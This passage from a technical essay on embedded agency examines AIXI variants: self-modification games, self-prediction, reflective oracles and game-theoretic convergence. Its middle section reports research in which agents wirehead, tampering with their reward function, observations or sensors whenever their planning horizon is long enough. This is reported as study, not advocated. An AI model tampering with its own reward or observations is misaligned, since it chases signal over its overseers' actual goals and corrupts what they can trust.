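The game by Soares described earlier tests a different weakness. AIXItl loses because it cannot rewrite its own program. The agent holds goods worth $1 and can trade them for goods worth $100 only if eight registers (memory slots) in its computer contain a simple program that commits it to the trade.

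Soares adds a second game in which the other player measures the heat of the agent's computer. If both cooperate, each gets 2. A long calculation would show the agent how to exploit the other player and get 3, but it would also warm the computer, and a wary player would then refuse to cooperate, leaving each with 1. AIXItl runs a huge number of programs in every cycle and has no action that stops them, so it always looks suspicious to the other player. MC-AIXI cannot choose to run fewer simulations either, although a small version might stay cool enough for the other player to cooperate.

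One possible reply is to run AIXItl inside a wrapper, so that the machine runs AIXItl's output as a new program and then restores AIXItl from a backup. This lets AIXItl fill the registers, but it doesn't solve the heat problem, since the full search still precedes every output. AIXItl also wouldn't account for the fact that its future actions depend on the backup. If it instead had direct access to its own code and no backup, it would probably break itself before it learned the rules.

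### Whether being computable helps

Unlike AIXI, AIXItl is an ordinary program, so the environments in ξ include some that contain a computer running AIXItl. But each candidate program that AIXItl evaluates has only t steps per cycle, while AIXItl itself needs about 2^l · t. If candidates can be up to l = 20 bits long, a candidate would need about a million times its step limit to simulate AIXItl.

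A candidate program might prove something about AIXItl without running it, but AIXItl would still choose actions as if one candidate stayed in control from then on. MC-AIXI's context trees are even further from representing the agent that uses them. Computability removes the logical barrier to an accurate self-model, but neither agent uses one.

Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, study cases between full separation and full embedding. They call an agent dualistic if its actions affect only the state of the world, and partially embedded if they can also affect some part of the agent, such as its sensors, reward function or beliefs. Which parts it has a reason to alter depends on how its reward is calculated:

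- If the reward depends directly on the state of the world, the agent gains by changing the reward signal or the reward function, but not by changing its observations.
- If the reward depends on observations, it also gains by altering the observations or the process that produces them.
- If the reward depends on beliefs, it may gain by altering the beliefs or the rule that updates them. The paper leaves open whether exact Bayesian updating would prevent this.

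Majha and colleagues extended the AIXIjs wireheading demonstration with special tiles that changed the reward function, the observations or the process that produces observations. In mazes 7 to 20 squares wide, the agents sometimes missed the opportunity to wirehead, but took it consistently when the planning horizon was long enough. This supports the earlier conclusion that a short horizon can prevent wireheading. The researchers did not report how often agents missed the opportunity, and they did not test changes to beliefs.

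MC-AIXI has no reason to corrupt its own beliefs. Its planner uses the current context trees to predict future reward bits, so editing the trees to predict higher rewards would not make those rewards more likely. MC-AIXI treats the tiles that Majha and colleagues tested alike, because higher rewards follow each one.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The most direct way to make AIXI part of its world is to have one universal prior predict actions and percepts together. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls the result joint AIXI and shows that it can fail to learn. This can happen because a hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions, even if it predicts percepts badly.

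For example, suppose each cycle has two action bits and one percept bit, which copies the first action bit. Hypothesis A predicts the percept correctly but treats the action bits as coin flips, while hypothesis B predicts the actions correctly but treats the percept as a coin flip. After ten cycles, B's weight relative to A's has grown by a factor of 1,024. In ordinary AIXI, which scores only percepts, A's weight would have grown by that factor relative to B's. A longer program that predicted both actions and percepts correctly would eventually outweigh both hypotheses, but it exists only if some program can predict the actions.

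The paper proves a failure in an even simpler environment, where the percept copies the action. For some uncomputable sequence of actions, the joint prior's probability for the correct percept does not converge to 1. Normalising the prior fixes this for deterministic environments, by the same theorem that limits repeated deception. The proof uses actions chosen to produce the failure, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

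A joint version of MC-AIXI would not have this problem if it kept a separate context tree for each bit. How well it predicted action bits would then not affect the trees that predict percepts. Those trees would soon learn that the percept copies the action, however the agent chose its actions. But the separation would also stop the agent from using what it knows about itself to understand others.

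The main aim of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* is to use self-knowledge in this way. Its agents assign probabilities to whole "universes" that each include the agent itself. Similar agents can share part of their description, so a universe that contains them is simpler and gets more prior weight. An agent can therefore treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do.

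In a prisoner's dilemma, two players might get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If an agent treats the other's choice as independent of its own, defecting is always better. If it expects the other to make the same choice with probability p, cooperating yields an expected 3p and defecting yields 5(1 − p) + p, so it cooperates when p is above 5/7. The paper proves that its agents converge to a stable pattern in which each responds optimally to its own beliefs, provided those beliefs give some weight to the true universe.

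Exact copies of MC-AIXI could learn to cooperate without predicting themselves. If they received the same percepts and used the same random numbers, they would always make the same move, and each agent's context trees would learn that cooperating earns a reward of 3 and defecting earns 1. With different random numbers, their exploratory moves would be independent, and each would learn that defecting earns a higher reward.

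### Reflective oracles

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a version of AIXI whose environments can contain agents as powerful as itself. It uses a reflective oracle, which answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above some number p, where the program may itself consult the oracle.

This could create a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about which of its own outputs is more likely and then produce the other one. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the probability is exactly p, so this program outputs 0 and 1 equally often.

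Random answers also resolve ties between actions, which are part of why exact AIXI is so hard to compute. To choose between two actions, the agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when the first action has the higher value. If the values are equal, either answer gives an optimal action. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, so the agent's optimal policy is too, which is not guaranteed for exact AIXI.

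The oracle also assigns the missing probability to percepts, in an arbitrary but consistent way. The death-seeking result therefore no longer applies, but death also no longer automatically has the value of 0 that makes AIXI avoid it. The particular oracle determines what the agent expects when an environment program stops.

Dogmatic priors remain a problem. Suppose two agents play matching pennies, where the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second wins only a third of the rounds, although it could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. A dogmatic prior can make both agents keep these policies forever. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using Thompson sampling converge to policies where neither agent could gain much by changing its own. *Limit-Computable Grains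 of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* shows that ordinary Bayesian agents also do so when they repeatedly play a game whose rules they know.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* considers reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embeddedness. Its main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

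A program can approximate the oracle by building a table of answers to the first k questions, checking it for contradictions, and revising earlier answers when it cannot extend the table. Even with only ten questions and each answer rounded to a multiple of 1/1,024, there are about 10^30 possible tables. There is no way to tell when an answer is final, so an agent that acts on the table after a finite time may rely on predictions about itself that the program would later revise.
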